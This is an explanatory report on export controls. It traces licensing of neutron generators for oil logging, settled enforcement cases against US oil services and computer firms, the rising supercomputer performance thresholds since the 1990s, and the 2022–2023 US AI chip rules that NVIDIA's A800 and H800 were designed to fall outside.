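Oil services companies normally operate logging tools themselves. The company in the example would send its own crew to the well, lower the tool, record the measurements and take the tool away. Its customer, the oil producer, pays for the data and never owns the generator. The shipment to Angola is still an export under US law, because the hardware leaves the United States.

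Keeping custody makes diversion harder because the tool is due back at the company's base after each job, and staff there would notice if it were missing. When the tube wears out, the company can send it back to the United States under another NRC general licence if the recipient there is allowed to hold the tritium. After an ordinary sale, the exporter may hear nothing until the customer orders a new tube.

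Canada's application asks for the place of final use, but a tool that moves from well to well has no single place of use. The company can give the address of its base and the region where it works, so officials know who is responsible for the tool but not where it is on a given day.

The NRC has gone furthest in making custody part of the law, although its provisions cover radioactive sources, not generators. Many logging tools use americium-241 mixed with beryllium to produce neutrons, and NRC export licences for these sources can require the oil services company to keep control of the material while it is abroad. For the stronger sources, the regulations also recognise "exceptional circumstances", one of which is that the exporting company keeps control of the material the whole time it is outside the United States and removes it at the end. The NRC's commissioners themselves review applications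 that rely on these circumstances.

ECCN 3A231 contains no such condition, though BIS can add conditions to an individual licence. BIS also has a general exception for tools that companies take abroad temporarily, if they keep the tools under their effective control. The exception is limited to certain destinations and uses, and a company would have to check these limits before relying on it for a generator.

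An owner's custody of its tools mainly protects against a dishonest customer. It does not stop the owner from shipping them without the necessary licences, as the oil services company Weatherford did. Custody would also be a weaker safeguard for AI chips, since customers can use them remotely while the owner keeps the hardware.

### Replacing radioactive sources

Export licensing can also hinder radiation safety. Americium-241 has a half-life of more than 400 years, so a lost or stolen logging source stays dangerous for centuries. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, encourages companies to replace high-risk radioactive sources with other technology. For a logging company, the obvious replacement is a neutron generator.

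US export rules make it harder to ship a D-T neutron generator than the americium source it replaces. Under the general licence in the eCFR, an oil services company can send americium to Angola, a restricted destination, without applying for approval. The americium must be in petroleum exploration equipment, with at most 16 curies per device and 200 curies per country each year, enough for about a dozen sources of that size. The company has to report these exports. To send a D-T generator there, it needs an individual licence from BIS and an end-use statement.

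The difference makes sense if the only concern is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs a burst of neutrons at a particular moment, which a pulsed generator can supply, while an americium source emits neutrons all the time. But the difference also gives companies a reason to keep using americium sources, which is a problem for a government that worries about stolen radioactive material.

A company that switches from americium sources to neutron generators will also need permission for replacement tubes for as long as it works outside Country Group A:4, because the tubes wear out, while an americium source can work for decades. A licence for several tubes at once would reduce the paperwork but not remove it.

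Licensing is probably not the main obstacle to replacing americium sources with neutron generators. Engineers have decades of measurements from americium sources and can't compare them directly with readings from a D-T tube, whose faster neutrons behave differently in rock. Generators are also more complicated to maintain. But governments could fix the licensing problem themselves. BIS could create an exception for logging generators that stay in the exporter's custody, with annual limits and reporting like those the NRC already uses for americium. It could keep every D-T tube on the control list and still let exporters take the tool to Angola without an individual application.

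## Neutron tools exported without licences: Weatherford and Halliburton

Weatherford and Halliburton, two large American oil services companies, each paid millions of dollars to settle US export cases that involved neutron generators sent abroad without a licence. A third company, Western Geophysical, had licences for its seismic equipment but, according to BIS, did not comply with one of their conditions.

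### Weatherford's eleven exports

In November 2013, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Weatherford International Ltd* settled 174 alleged violations by Weatherford, of Houston, and four of its subsidiaries and affiliates. Eleven of the alleged violations concerned "pulse neutron decay tools", which fall under ECCN 3A231. These tools send bursts of neutrons into the rock around a well and measure how quickly the neutrons disappear. Salt water absorbs neutrons faster than oil does.

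BIS alleges that Weatherford exported these tools to Venezuela nine times and to Mexico twice without the licences then required for both destinations. The first two exports were on 14 March 2002 and the last was on 27 February 2007. BIS listed the date and destination of each export, but not how many tools it contained or what they were worth.

To prove these charges, BIS would have needed to show that the tools were on the control list, that they went to a country for which a licence was required, and that Weatherford didn't have one. The tools' output would not have mattered, since the US entry had no threshold at the time.

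In the neutron charges, BIS alleged only that the exports lacked the required licences. It did not accuse Weatherford of supplying a weapons programme or of knowing that these exports broke the rules. Elsewhere in the order, it did allege that Weatherford knowingly violated the embargoes on Cuba and Iran and that some of the subsidiaries set out to evade them. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they agreed not to deny them in public.

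The two exports to Mexico would not have needed a licence after August 2014, when BIS dropped the requirement for that country.

### A small part of a sanctions case

Most of the Weatherford case had nothing to do with neutrons.

| Destination | Charges | Equipment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 86 | Unlisted drilling and well equipment | Up to about $29 million |
| Cuba | 76 | Unlisted drilling equipment | Up to $20 million |
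| Venezuela and Mexico | 11 | Pulse neutron decay tools (3A231) | Not given |
| Syria | 1 | Unlisted well equipment | About $0.7 million |

The unlisted equipment included drill collars and the motors that turn drill bits. It needed US authorisation only because of its destination. There were also more charges than shipments, because BIS charged both the parent company and its subsidiaries over many of the same exports.

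Weatherford and the four other companies agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $50 million, the largest civil penalty it had ever imposed, according to its press release *Texas Company to Pay $100 Million for Export Violations* (2013). Weatherford also owed $48 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back charges as long as a company keeps to the terms. Two subsidiaries pleaded guilty and faced $2 million in criminal fines, which brought the total to $100 million.

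BIS did not divide its $50 million penalty between the charges, so how much of it Weatherford paid for exporting the neutron tools is not public. The legal maximum, which was $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, gives a rough idea. At $250,000 each, eleven violations come to $2.75 million, or 5.5% of the BIS penalty, though the maximum would be higher for any export worth more than $125,000.

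Officials presented the case as one about sanctions. Fortune's *Weatherford's Sudan ops come back to haunt it* (2013) quotes Adam Szubin, who ran the Treasury's sanctions office, on the government's commitment to pursuing companies that violate "our sanctions". The remedies had the same focus. Weatherford had to hire an outside expert to audit its exports for 2012, 2013 and 2014, but only those to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The audits would not have covered another unlicensed neutron tool sent to Venezuela in those years.

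### Halliburton and Libya

The Halliburton case is older, and the public evidence about the generators is weaker. A US ban on all trade with Libya had been in force since 1986. *Halliburton under Investigation by US Government for Sales to Libya* (1992), an article in the Middle Eastern oil industry newsletter MEES, reported that a federal grand jury was investigating two Halliburton subsidiaries, including Halliburton Logging Services, over sales of oilfield equipment to Libya between 1987 and 1991.

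On 25 July 1995, Halliburton pleaded guilty in a federal court in Houston to three violations of the ban on exports to Libya. The court fined it $1.2 million, according to a Halliburton stock market filing. In an earlier filing, the company attributed the exports to former subsidiaries. The Commerce Department imposed a separate civil penalty of $2.6 million, according to MEES's *US Imposes $3.8Mn Penalty On Halliburton For Exports To Libya* (1995).

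The details about the neutron generators come from press accounts that disagree. A Houston Press feature from about 1998 describes 68 illegal shipments to Libya through Halliburton subsidiaries in Italy and Germany. One shipment, in the late 1980s, included a neutron pulse generator, which Commerce Department officials said could be adapted to trigger a nuclear weapon. The feature identifies Halliburton Geophysical Services as the American company involved. Arab News' *US Probes Halliburton Deals in Cheney Era* reports that the government charged Halliburton Logging Services with shipping six of the generators through Italy.

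Both accounts could be right, since the grand jury was investigating two subsidiaries, but one account could also be a garbled version of the other. It seems safe to conclude that at least one generator went to Libya through Europe. The figure of six comes only from one news story written years later.

The case provides little evidence of how well the control list works. The total embargo banned sales of drill bits as well as neutron generators, so Halliburton would have broken the law whether or not the generator was on a list. The sales also came before the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first dual-use list, which dates from 1992.

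The case shows how much enforcement depends on other governments. European countries had not joined the American embargo, and a US customs official complained to the Houston Press that investigators had no means of getting evidence from abroad. The official contrasted the oil equipment with drugs, which every government wants to stop. Neutron generators now fall between the two, because Italy and Germany also control them. Their officials would have their own reason to help with a case about a generator, though perhaps not with one about drill bits.

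### A custody condition off China

BIS can also approve an export on the condition that the exporter monitors the item. Such conditions can be demanding, as BIS's case against Western Geophysical, another Houston company, shows. Western had three licences to send seismic streamers to China and lease them to three Chinese organisations. A streamer is a long cable of underwater microphones that a ship tows to map the rock beneath the seabed. The United States controlled the equipment for national security reasons, probably because similar cables can be used to detect submarines.

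According to the charging letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the licences at first required supervision 24 hours a day whenever the equipment was not in use at sea. A later, less demanding version required Western to store the equipment in a locked container and have a national of a former CoCom country go inside once a week to inspect it. CoCom was the Cold War committee through which the United States and 16 allies coordinated export controls. China was not a member, so a Chinese employee could not do the inspection.

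BIS alleged that Western inspected the equipment inadequately, or not at all, for 26 weeks between June and November 2000. Across three licences, that came to 78 weekly inspections. BIS charged Western twice for each one, once for breaching the licence and once for knowing about the breach, making 156 charges. About six years later, Western settled for $1,965,600, or $25,200 per inspection, without admitting or denying the allegations.

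None of the charges involved theft, copying or military use of the streamers. The main advantage of a custody condition is that a missed weekly inspection is a clear violation, which BIS can penalise before any harm results. A false end-use statement may not come to light until somebody misuses the item. The weakness is that the exporter does the inspecting, so officials in Washington can't tell a container that nobody has visited for six months from one with a perfect record, at least until somebody asks for the paperwork.

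Companies can keep licence conditions more easily when the conditions match what they would do anyway. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence lets Halliburton take americium logging sources to Colombia, Ecuador, Peru, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago. The sources must stay in the custody of Halliburton or its subsidiaries, and in a secure facility when not in use. Halliburton can meet these conditions with little extra effort because its own crews operate the tools. Western, however, had to find a foreign inspector every week to look at equipment idle in storage, a task with no benefit to its business.

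A similar licence condition would suit neutron logging tools, but it would not have prevented the exports in the Weatherford case. It would bind only exporters who get a licence, and BIS alleges that Weatherford never got one.

### What the cases can prove

The rule for D-T generators could hardly be clearer, but according to BIS, Weatherford failed to follow it for five years, even though it had access to specialist export lawyers and had consulted some in 2005 about its Cuban business. One plausible explanation is inattention. Most of what an oil services company ships to Venezuela is ordinary steel equipment that isn't on any control list, and an employee who handles it every day may not realise that one tool in the warehouse is different. Clear wording helps only if somebody checks the list, so a stricter or more precise entry would not have fixed inattention, though better training for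 shipping staff might have.

Penalties also come late. Weatherford settled more than 11 years after its first alleged neutron export and almost seven years after its last. Halliburton's plea came four to eight years after the sales. The government noticed sooner than these gaps suggest, since the grand jury was already investigating Halliburton in 1992, three years before the plea. But slow cases were common. In *Message to the Congress on Economic Sanctions Against Libya*, President Clinton (1996) reported two guilty verdicts from November 1995, one over trailers exported in 1991 and the other over oilfield equipment shipped in 1992, and said both resulted from lengthy investigations.

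A penalty imposed several years after an unlicensed export can come after the neutron generator has worn out. Even Sodern's longest-lived tube would last only about a year and a half in continuous use. The penalty can still discourage other exporters, but it can't recover the generator.

It is also almost impossible to estimate from the known cases how many others there were. Weatherford's eleven unlicensed exports would imply another eleven undiscovered ones if BIS finds half of all such exports, and about 200 if it finds one in twenty. BIS has not explained how it learned about Weatherford's neutron tools. Its investigators may have come across them while looking into the sales to Cuba and Iran, in which case a company that avoided embargoed countries might never have attracted attention.

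The companies that settle differ from the people governments worry about most. Weatherford and Halliburton had headquarters in the United States, years of business records and a great deal to lose if BIS cut off their exports. A small trading firm that a weapons programme sets up to buy a single generator has none of these. Neither case shows that a generator ended up in a weapons programme or that licensing kept one out. Evidence that licensing works would have to come from refused applications and abandoned orders, which don't lead to penalties.

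Even perfect enforcement would stop only buyers who depend on imports. The United States and France have made neutron generators for their own nuclear weapons, and another government with enough money, skilled engineers and a supply of tritium could try to do the same.

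## Computer export thresholds since the 1990s

The control list entry for neutron generators has changed once in substance since 1992. Between 1992 and 2002, the United States raised its main computer export threshold seven times, from 195 to 190,000 on the same scale.

The US government worried about exports of powerful computers because other governments could use them to design weapons, break codes and detect submarines. At first it controlled specific models by name. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, coordinated their exports of the ten or so fastest machines. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary, according to *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the US government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of named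 machines with a performance threshold.

### How MTOPS worked

The export thresholds applied to a computer's "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CoCom, the Cold War export committee, had adopted the measure in 1990. The calculation multiplies each processor's peak arithmetic rate by a factor for the length of the numbers, 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit one counts as two-thirds. It then adds the results for all the processors, with a small discount for each one after the first.

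The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published manufacturers' figures for how the sum grows as processors are added in *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). One Pentium III Xeon processor, a common server chip of the time, scored 1,283 MTOPS. A computer with two scored 2,383, one with four scored 4,584 and one with eight scored 8,983. Each extra processor added about 1,100, or 86% of the first one's score.

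MTOPS, like TPP, the later measure for AI chips, was calculated from the hardware specification without running a test. CoCom's members wanted this because test results depend on the software. However, two computers with the same score could perform very differently. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) criticises MTOPS for relying heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignoring how quickly data moves between the processor and memory. At a 1997 meeting, officials, academics and industry representatives found that actual performance varied by a factor of two relative to the MTOPS score.

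### Seven increases

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the thresholds. The table gives the thresholds for China, Russia and about 50 other countries that the US government placed in "tier 3", the third of four levels of concern, in 1996. Until August 2000, military buyers in those countries faced a lower threshold than civilian buyers.

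| Date announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Ordinary machine at or near that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Silicon Graphics workstations, by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Pentium III desktop chip (1,710), October 1999 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | Eight-processor Pentium III server (8,983) and AMD Athlon desktop chip (2,130), October 1999 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Pentium III servers with eight processors (12,251) and four (6,250), due July 2000 |
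| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Four-processor server (about 24,000), due late 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor server (26,000), due early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | No single machine, but clusters had reached about 70,000 by 1999 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor Itanium server (190,000), due early 2002 |

The early thresholds were meant to separate supercomputers from everything else, but ordinary machines later reached them. From 1999 the White House instead asked chip makers what they would be selling in the next several months and set the threshold at about that level. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 civilian threshold.

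### Why clusters defeated the measure

MTOPS ratings applied to each exported computer individually. A buyer could use a network and special software to link ordinary computers into a cluster that shares the work on one problem. None of the computers in the cluster had to be powerful enough to require a licence.

GAO reported that by 2000 engineers had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, more than twice the licence threshold of 28,000 for China and Russia. In theory, a dozen of the 6,100-MTOPS chips due that autumn would have been enough to reach 70,000. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. Some of the software was free on the internet. One Indian computing centre advertised its own cluster design even though it was on the US government's list of buyers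 that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction.

A cluster was not as good as a supercomputer with the same score. Goodman and colleagues estimated that the networks between ordinary workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a purpose-built machine. This hardly matters for a job that splits into independent pieces, such as analysing a thousand separate images, but it matters a great deal in a weather forecast, where each patch of the atmosphere affects its neighbours and the processors must keep exchanging results. Livermore found that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters were also hard to run. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

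Buyers could also upgrade a computer after it arrived. In 1995 a customer could spend a few hundred thousand dollars on the basic version of a large server, which fell below the export threshold, and add processor boards later without calling the manufacturer. GAO described a proposal to rate each computer by the most processors it could hold, but a buyer could still have fitted newer chips or linked several machines together. Another proposal was to require licenses for the networking equipment, but factories all over the world already made it.

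In January 2003 the United States also removed most licence requirements for general-purpose microprocessors, but kept them for military users in countries such as China and for states it accused of supporting terrorism.

### Weighted teraflops

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of governments that replaced CoCom, approved a new measure in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in 2006. "Adjusted peak performance", or APP, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations often need. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT):

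APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of these operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, as the classic Cray supercomputers did.

The threshold in 2006 was 0.75 WT. Suppose an ordinary processor runs at 3 billion cycles per second and completes four 64-bit operations per cycle. Its rate is 12 billion operations per second, or 0.012 teraflops, and its score is 0.012 × 0.3 = 0.0036 WT. A computer would need 209 of these processors to exceed the threshold, and together they would perform about 2.5 trillion operations per second. A vector machine would reach the threshold at about 0.83 trillion.

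The weights probably reflect the trouble with clusters. A Defense Department official had told GAO that the computers worth denying to other countries were those that could solve military problems clusters could not. These were mostly traditional supercomputers with specialised processors, and industry experts estimated the whole market at about 300 a year. Officials could track 300 machines far more easily than millions of PCs.

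Thresholds kept rising under the new measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017) raised the threshold from 12.5 to 16 WT on 25 September 2017. It rose to 29 WT the following year and had reached 70 WT by 2023, 93 times the original figure.

APP is also a poor measure for AI, which mostly uses numbers shorter than 64 bits. A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is at 16 bits. The AI chip rules of 2022 therefore needed a different measure.

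### A test for a workable threshold

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether any threshold could work. They argued that computer controls depend on three premises: some important military problems require very powerful computers, some countries of concern are capable of using such computers for those problems, and governments can control the machines. If all three hold, a workable threshold lies above the most powerful computer that governments can't control and below the computing power that the worrying applications require.

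The lower limit depends on how a computer is sold as well as how fast it is. A machine is harder to control if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade, sold through dealers and installed in large numbers. Companies' estimates of how many installed machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study assumed that a successful model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once thousands were in use and a second-hand market had developed. It also looked at what Russia, China and India could build for themselves, but by 1995 mass-market American machines had overtaken nearly all of their projects.

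For the upper limit, the researchers asked people who ran military applications what the smallest computer was that would do the job. They also used a government database of about 600 research and testing applications.

These were the results for mid-1995:

- The most powerful uncontrollable computer scored about 4,200 MTOPS.
- One group of military applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS. It included developing sonar and processing radar images.
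- Another group, which included military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000 MTOPS.

A threshold between 4,200 and 7,000 would therefore have passed the test. The threshold in force was 1,500, so exporters were applying for licences to sell computers that a determined buyer could get anyway.

The range was also about to disappear. The study forecast that uncontrollable machines would reach 4,800 MTOPS in 1996, 7,600 in 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. By 1997 the government would have to stop trying to control applications at 7,000 MTOPS and focus on those at 10,000. If machines became uncontrollable one year after launch, which the researchers thought possible for some models, thresholds below 7,000 would start to become outdated in 1996, but a threshold of 7,000 would probably last until early 1997. The researchers recommended repeating the analysis at least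 once a year.

In January 1996 the government set the civilian threshold for tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the range, and the military threshold at 2,000, less than half of what the study considered enforceable. A Chinese military institute could in principle have bought a 4,000-MTOPS server second-hand. The lower threshold could still have been useful if it was meant to make officials look at a sale, and the study accepted that a threshold might serve mainly to trigger closer investigation.

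The upper limit is the weaker half of the test because it relied on American practice, and scientists with worse computers sometimes write more efficient programs. Better methods also reduce the computing that a given problem needs. The researchers, who had only about three months, found that export controls could no longer prevent many military applications. Most of the research applications in the database needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. The study concluded that export controls could no longer deny anyone the computing needed to design a basic nuclear weapon, though they might slow work on more advanced ones.

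### Notices and inspections under the 1998 law

Under the 1996 rules, a company selling a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to decide for itself whether the buyer was civilian. In 1997 it emerged that several such computers had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without licences. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

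The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country without a licence. Other departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The Commerce Department also had to inspect every computer above that level after it arrived, whether or not it had been exported under a licence.

GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) covers the first results. Exporters sent 938 notices in just over 13 months, and the government let 828 of the sales go ahead without a licence. It required a licence for 101. It approved 16 of these applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, often because the exporter had not supplied enough information or had asked to withdraw the application. Exporters with returned applications could not ship the computers either.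 Nine of the 101 sales were to buyers who had previously received powerful computers without a licence, which suggests that officials noticed things the exporters had missed.

The inspections went less well.

| Destination | Computers exported, November 1997 to November 1998 | Inspections completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
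| Total | 390 | 104 (27%) |

China had refused inspections, citing sovereignty, until June 1998, when it agreed to allow them under certain conditions. The agreement did not enable inspections of the 105 computers that had already arrived. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese end-user certificate needed for an inspection, because the United States did not make exporters obtain one until 1999. Outside China, inspectors completed about half of the checks.

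An inspector recorded the computer's serial number and location, looked for upgrades and signs of military work, and asked who could use the machine remotely. All 104 completed inspections were favourable, meaning the inspector had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its declared use. This was limited evidence, since a computer could be used for weapons work the day after the visit. One unfinished inspection found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of the rules.

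The law also fixed the level for inspections at 2,000 MTOPS. By October 1999, a single AMD desktop chip exceeded it. The Commerce Department warned that it would soon be unable to inspect every computer, though GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when this would happen. Congress then allowed the level for inspections to rise with the level for notices. Even so, about 700 inspections were outstanding in January 2002, some for computers no longer advanced enough to control. In 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

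The volume of trade made this kind of checking difficult. GAO counted 4,092 powerful computers that the government approved for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, only 141 of which required a licence. By comparison, Sodern makes about a hundred neutron tubes a year.

### Silicon Graphics and the Russian laboratory

In 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer company, twice exported equipment to the All-Russian Institute for Technical Physics (Chelyabinsk-70), which develops, tests and maintains nuclear weapons. The exports included four Challenge L computers, upgrades and accessories.

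The company pleaded guilty to two felony charges on 6 January 2003 and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine, according to *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003), a US government collection of export cases. It also agreed to a $182,000 civil penalty for the exports to Russia, illegal exports to Israel, and missing reports on sales to three other countries. The settlement included a three-year ban on exports to Russia, which the government suspended on condition that the company committed no further violations there.

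Goodman and colleagues had named the Challenge series in 1995 as among the most powerful computers that governments could not control, because of dealers, resales and upgrades. At the time, Silicon Graphics was confident it knew where nearly all its machines were. In this case the buyer was a nuclear laboratory, which was a better warning than the computers' speed. The company exported the computers itself, so a working licence system could have stopped the sale whatever was happening in the second-hand market.

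The penalty came years later, as it did with Weatherford's neutron tools. By January 2003 the threshold for Russia was 190,000 MTOPS, and an ordinary new computer could outperform many of the machines that had needed a licence in 1996.

Diplomacy sometimes worked faster. Russia also obtained 16 IBM computers by evading US licence requirements and installed them at another weapons laboratory, in the closed town of Sarov. After two years of negotiations, it agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military institute in 1997, and the computer was back in the United States by November of that year.

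### Did the thresholds work?

One view is that the thresholds delayed hostile countries and had modest drawbacks. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. Countries subject to the controls had to pay more, wait longer and manage without the manufacturer's support. Apart from Japan, which had agreed to similar controls, American companies and their partners dominated the market, so foreign availability of finished machines was low.

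The cost to exporters looks small. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in 2004 the United States sold China $780 million of computers and components, about 3% of its worldwide exports of those goods, and that licence applications for China covered only $35 million of computer equipment, software and technology. These figures leave out sales that companies lost or never attempted, and the threshold was already very high in 2004.

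According to the 1995 forecast, a threshold of 7,000 MTOPS would keep computers of that power out of reach for only one to two years. Controls could also encourage foreign production. India's weather service bought a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the export safeguards kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers then built their own machine, the Param, from commercial chips. By 1995, more than 30 Param systems were in use in India and abroad, including in Russia.

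The opposing view is that the government simply raised the thresholds to keep up with the market. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. The increases of 1999 and 2000 fit this criticism, since the government set the thresholds just above the scores of servers that manufacturers were about to release. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on powerful computers, but kept them because the 1998 law required him to.

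Following the market was partly right, because under the 1995 test a threshold has to rise when more powerful computers become impossible to control. But the test also requires an assessment of the military uses that a higher threshold would allow, which the government did badly. In August 2000 the White House had to tell Congress about every significant military use of computers up to the new threshold of 28,000 MTOPS, and it described 22. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172, including 47 that ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the White House was releasing. Some of the 47 could probably have run on slower machines, but the White House did not say which. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) found that the report on the increase to 190,000 MTOPS had again concentrated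 on which computers were available.

If a 70,000-MTOPS cluster counts as an uncontrollable computer, the 28,000-MTOPS threshold was already far too low when the White House announced it. Goodman and colleagues had advised against counting clusters this way, because some problems needed a single, tightly connected machine. On their view, the controls still had a purpose in 2000, but a much narrower one than the threshold implied, and MTOPS could not identify the tightly connected machines that mattered.

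Some experts suggested a threshold that would move automatically. One proposal in GAO's 2000 report was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful. That would have kept ordinary servers exempt from licensing without the government having to announce a new threshold every few months. It would also have controlled every computer fast enough for the list, whether or not it had a dangerous use.

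## US chip thresholds from 2022 to 2025: the A800, H800 and H20

In October 2022 the United States went back to requiring export licenses for individual chips based on performance, almost 20 years after it had dropped most such requirements for ordinary microprocessors. It revised or extended the rules four times in the next two and a half years. During that time NVIDIA twice designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just outside the licensing criteria then in force.

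### The October 2022 test

The series began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which created ECCN 3A090 and applied it mainly to exports to China. A chip was on the list if it met both of these conditions:

- Its processing score, an early version of TPP, was at least 4,800.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and leaving out the connection to its working memory.

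The two thresholds closely match the A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre chip before the H100. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has links that carry 600 gigabytes per second, according to *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021), a paper on training methods. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4% above the score threshold, and its transfer rate is exactly at the transfer threshold. BIS seems to have treated the A100 as the weakest chip it wanted to stop.

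The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA could exempt a chip by keeping it below either threshold. Reducing processing performance would have slowed every calculation, so the company slowed the links between chips instead.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Score | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | On the list in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
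| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 trillion | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The A800 was already in production when Reuters reported on it in early November 2022, a month after the rule. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* noted that its other key specifications were reportedly the same or nearly the same as the A100's, and raised the question of whether NVIDIA had left itself room to sell a 500-gigabyte-per-second version the next year. NVIDIA did have that room, because the A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, and a chip with ten of them would still have passed.

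NVIDIA told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronews (2022), that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". This mattered because the entry also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate. With that wording, BIS ruled out the kind of software lock that weakened the Nuclear Suppliers Group's limit on frequency changers.

An export control entry that applies only to products that meet two thresholds can work well. The NSG's entry for triggered spark gaps is written this way, and a switch that is too slow or too weak to be covered is of little use for firing detonators, whereas a chip with links too slow to be covered can still train a model.

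Crossing the threshold also mattered more for chips than for neutron generators. Officials weigh applications for D-T generators case by case, but BIS planned to refuse most applications to send advanced chips to China. It expected the new chip controls to bring in 1,600 extra applications a year. A chip just above the threshold was nearly banned, while one just below it usually needed no licence. About $400 million of NVIDIA's quarterly sales were at risk, according to Fortune (2023), so the company had a strong incentive to design chips that fell below the threshold.

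### What the slower links cost

Slow links matter when chips have to wait for each other's results. A training job has to perform about 500 operations for every byte an A100 exchanges with its neighbours, or part of the chip sits idle. With the A800's slower links, the figure rises to about 750. The H800 lost more, because NVIDIA cut its link bandwidth from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400 while leaving its 16-bit arithmetic speed unchanged. It needs about 2,500 operations per byte, against 1,100 for the H100.

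Programmers can reorganise a job so that less data has to travel. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in groups of eight, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company describes the slower links as a significant constraint and explains how its engineers dealt with it:

- They avoided "tensor parallelism" during training. This method splits the calculations inside each layer of the model between several chips, which then have to swap results at every layer.
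- They relied more on "pipeline parallelism", which gives different layers to different chips, so that data crosses only where one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin. They also scheduled the transfers to run while the chips were busy with other calculations.
- They fitted each group of eight chips with eight fast network cards, which improved traffic between groups.

The H800 also has weaker 64-bit arithmetic than the H100, but that hardly matters for AI.

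So DeepSeek had to use skilled engineering time and extra network hardware to work around the restriction, and its training was probably still slower. It is hard to tell how much slower without the same training run on H100s. The restriction did not stop DeepSeek from becoming a leading AI company. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, report that DeepSeek also trained its R1 model on H800s, and that R1's release sent the Nasdaq share index down 3.1% in a day.

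In October 2023, BIS wrote that some chips not covered by its export controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those that were. It didn't name any products, but Allen and Goldston apply the phrase to the slightly weaker chips that American designers such as NVIDIA had continued to sell in China.

### The October 2023 test

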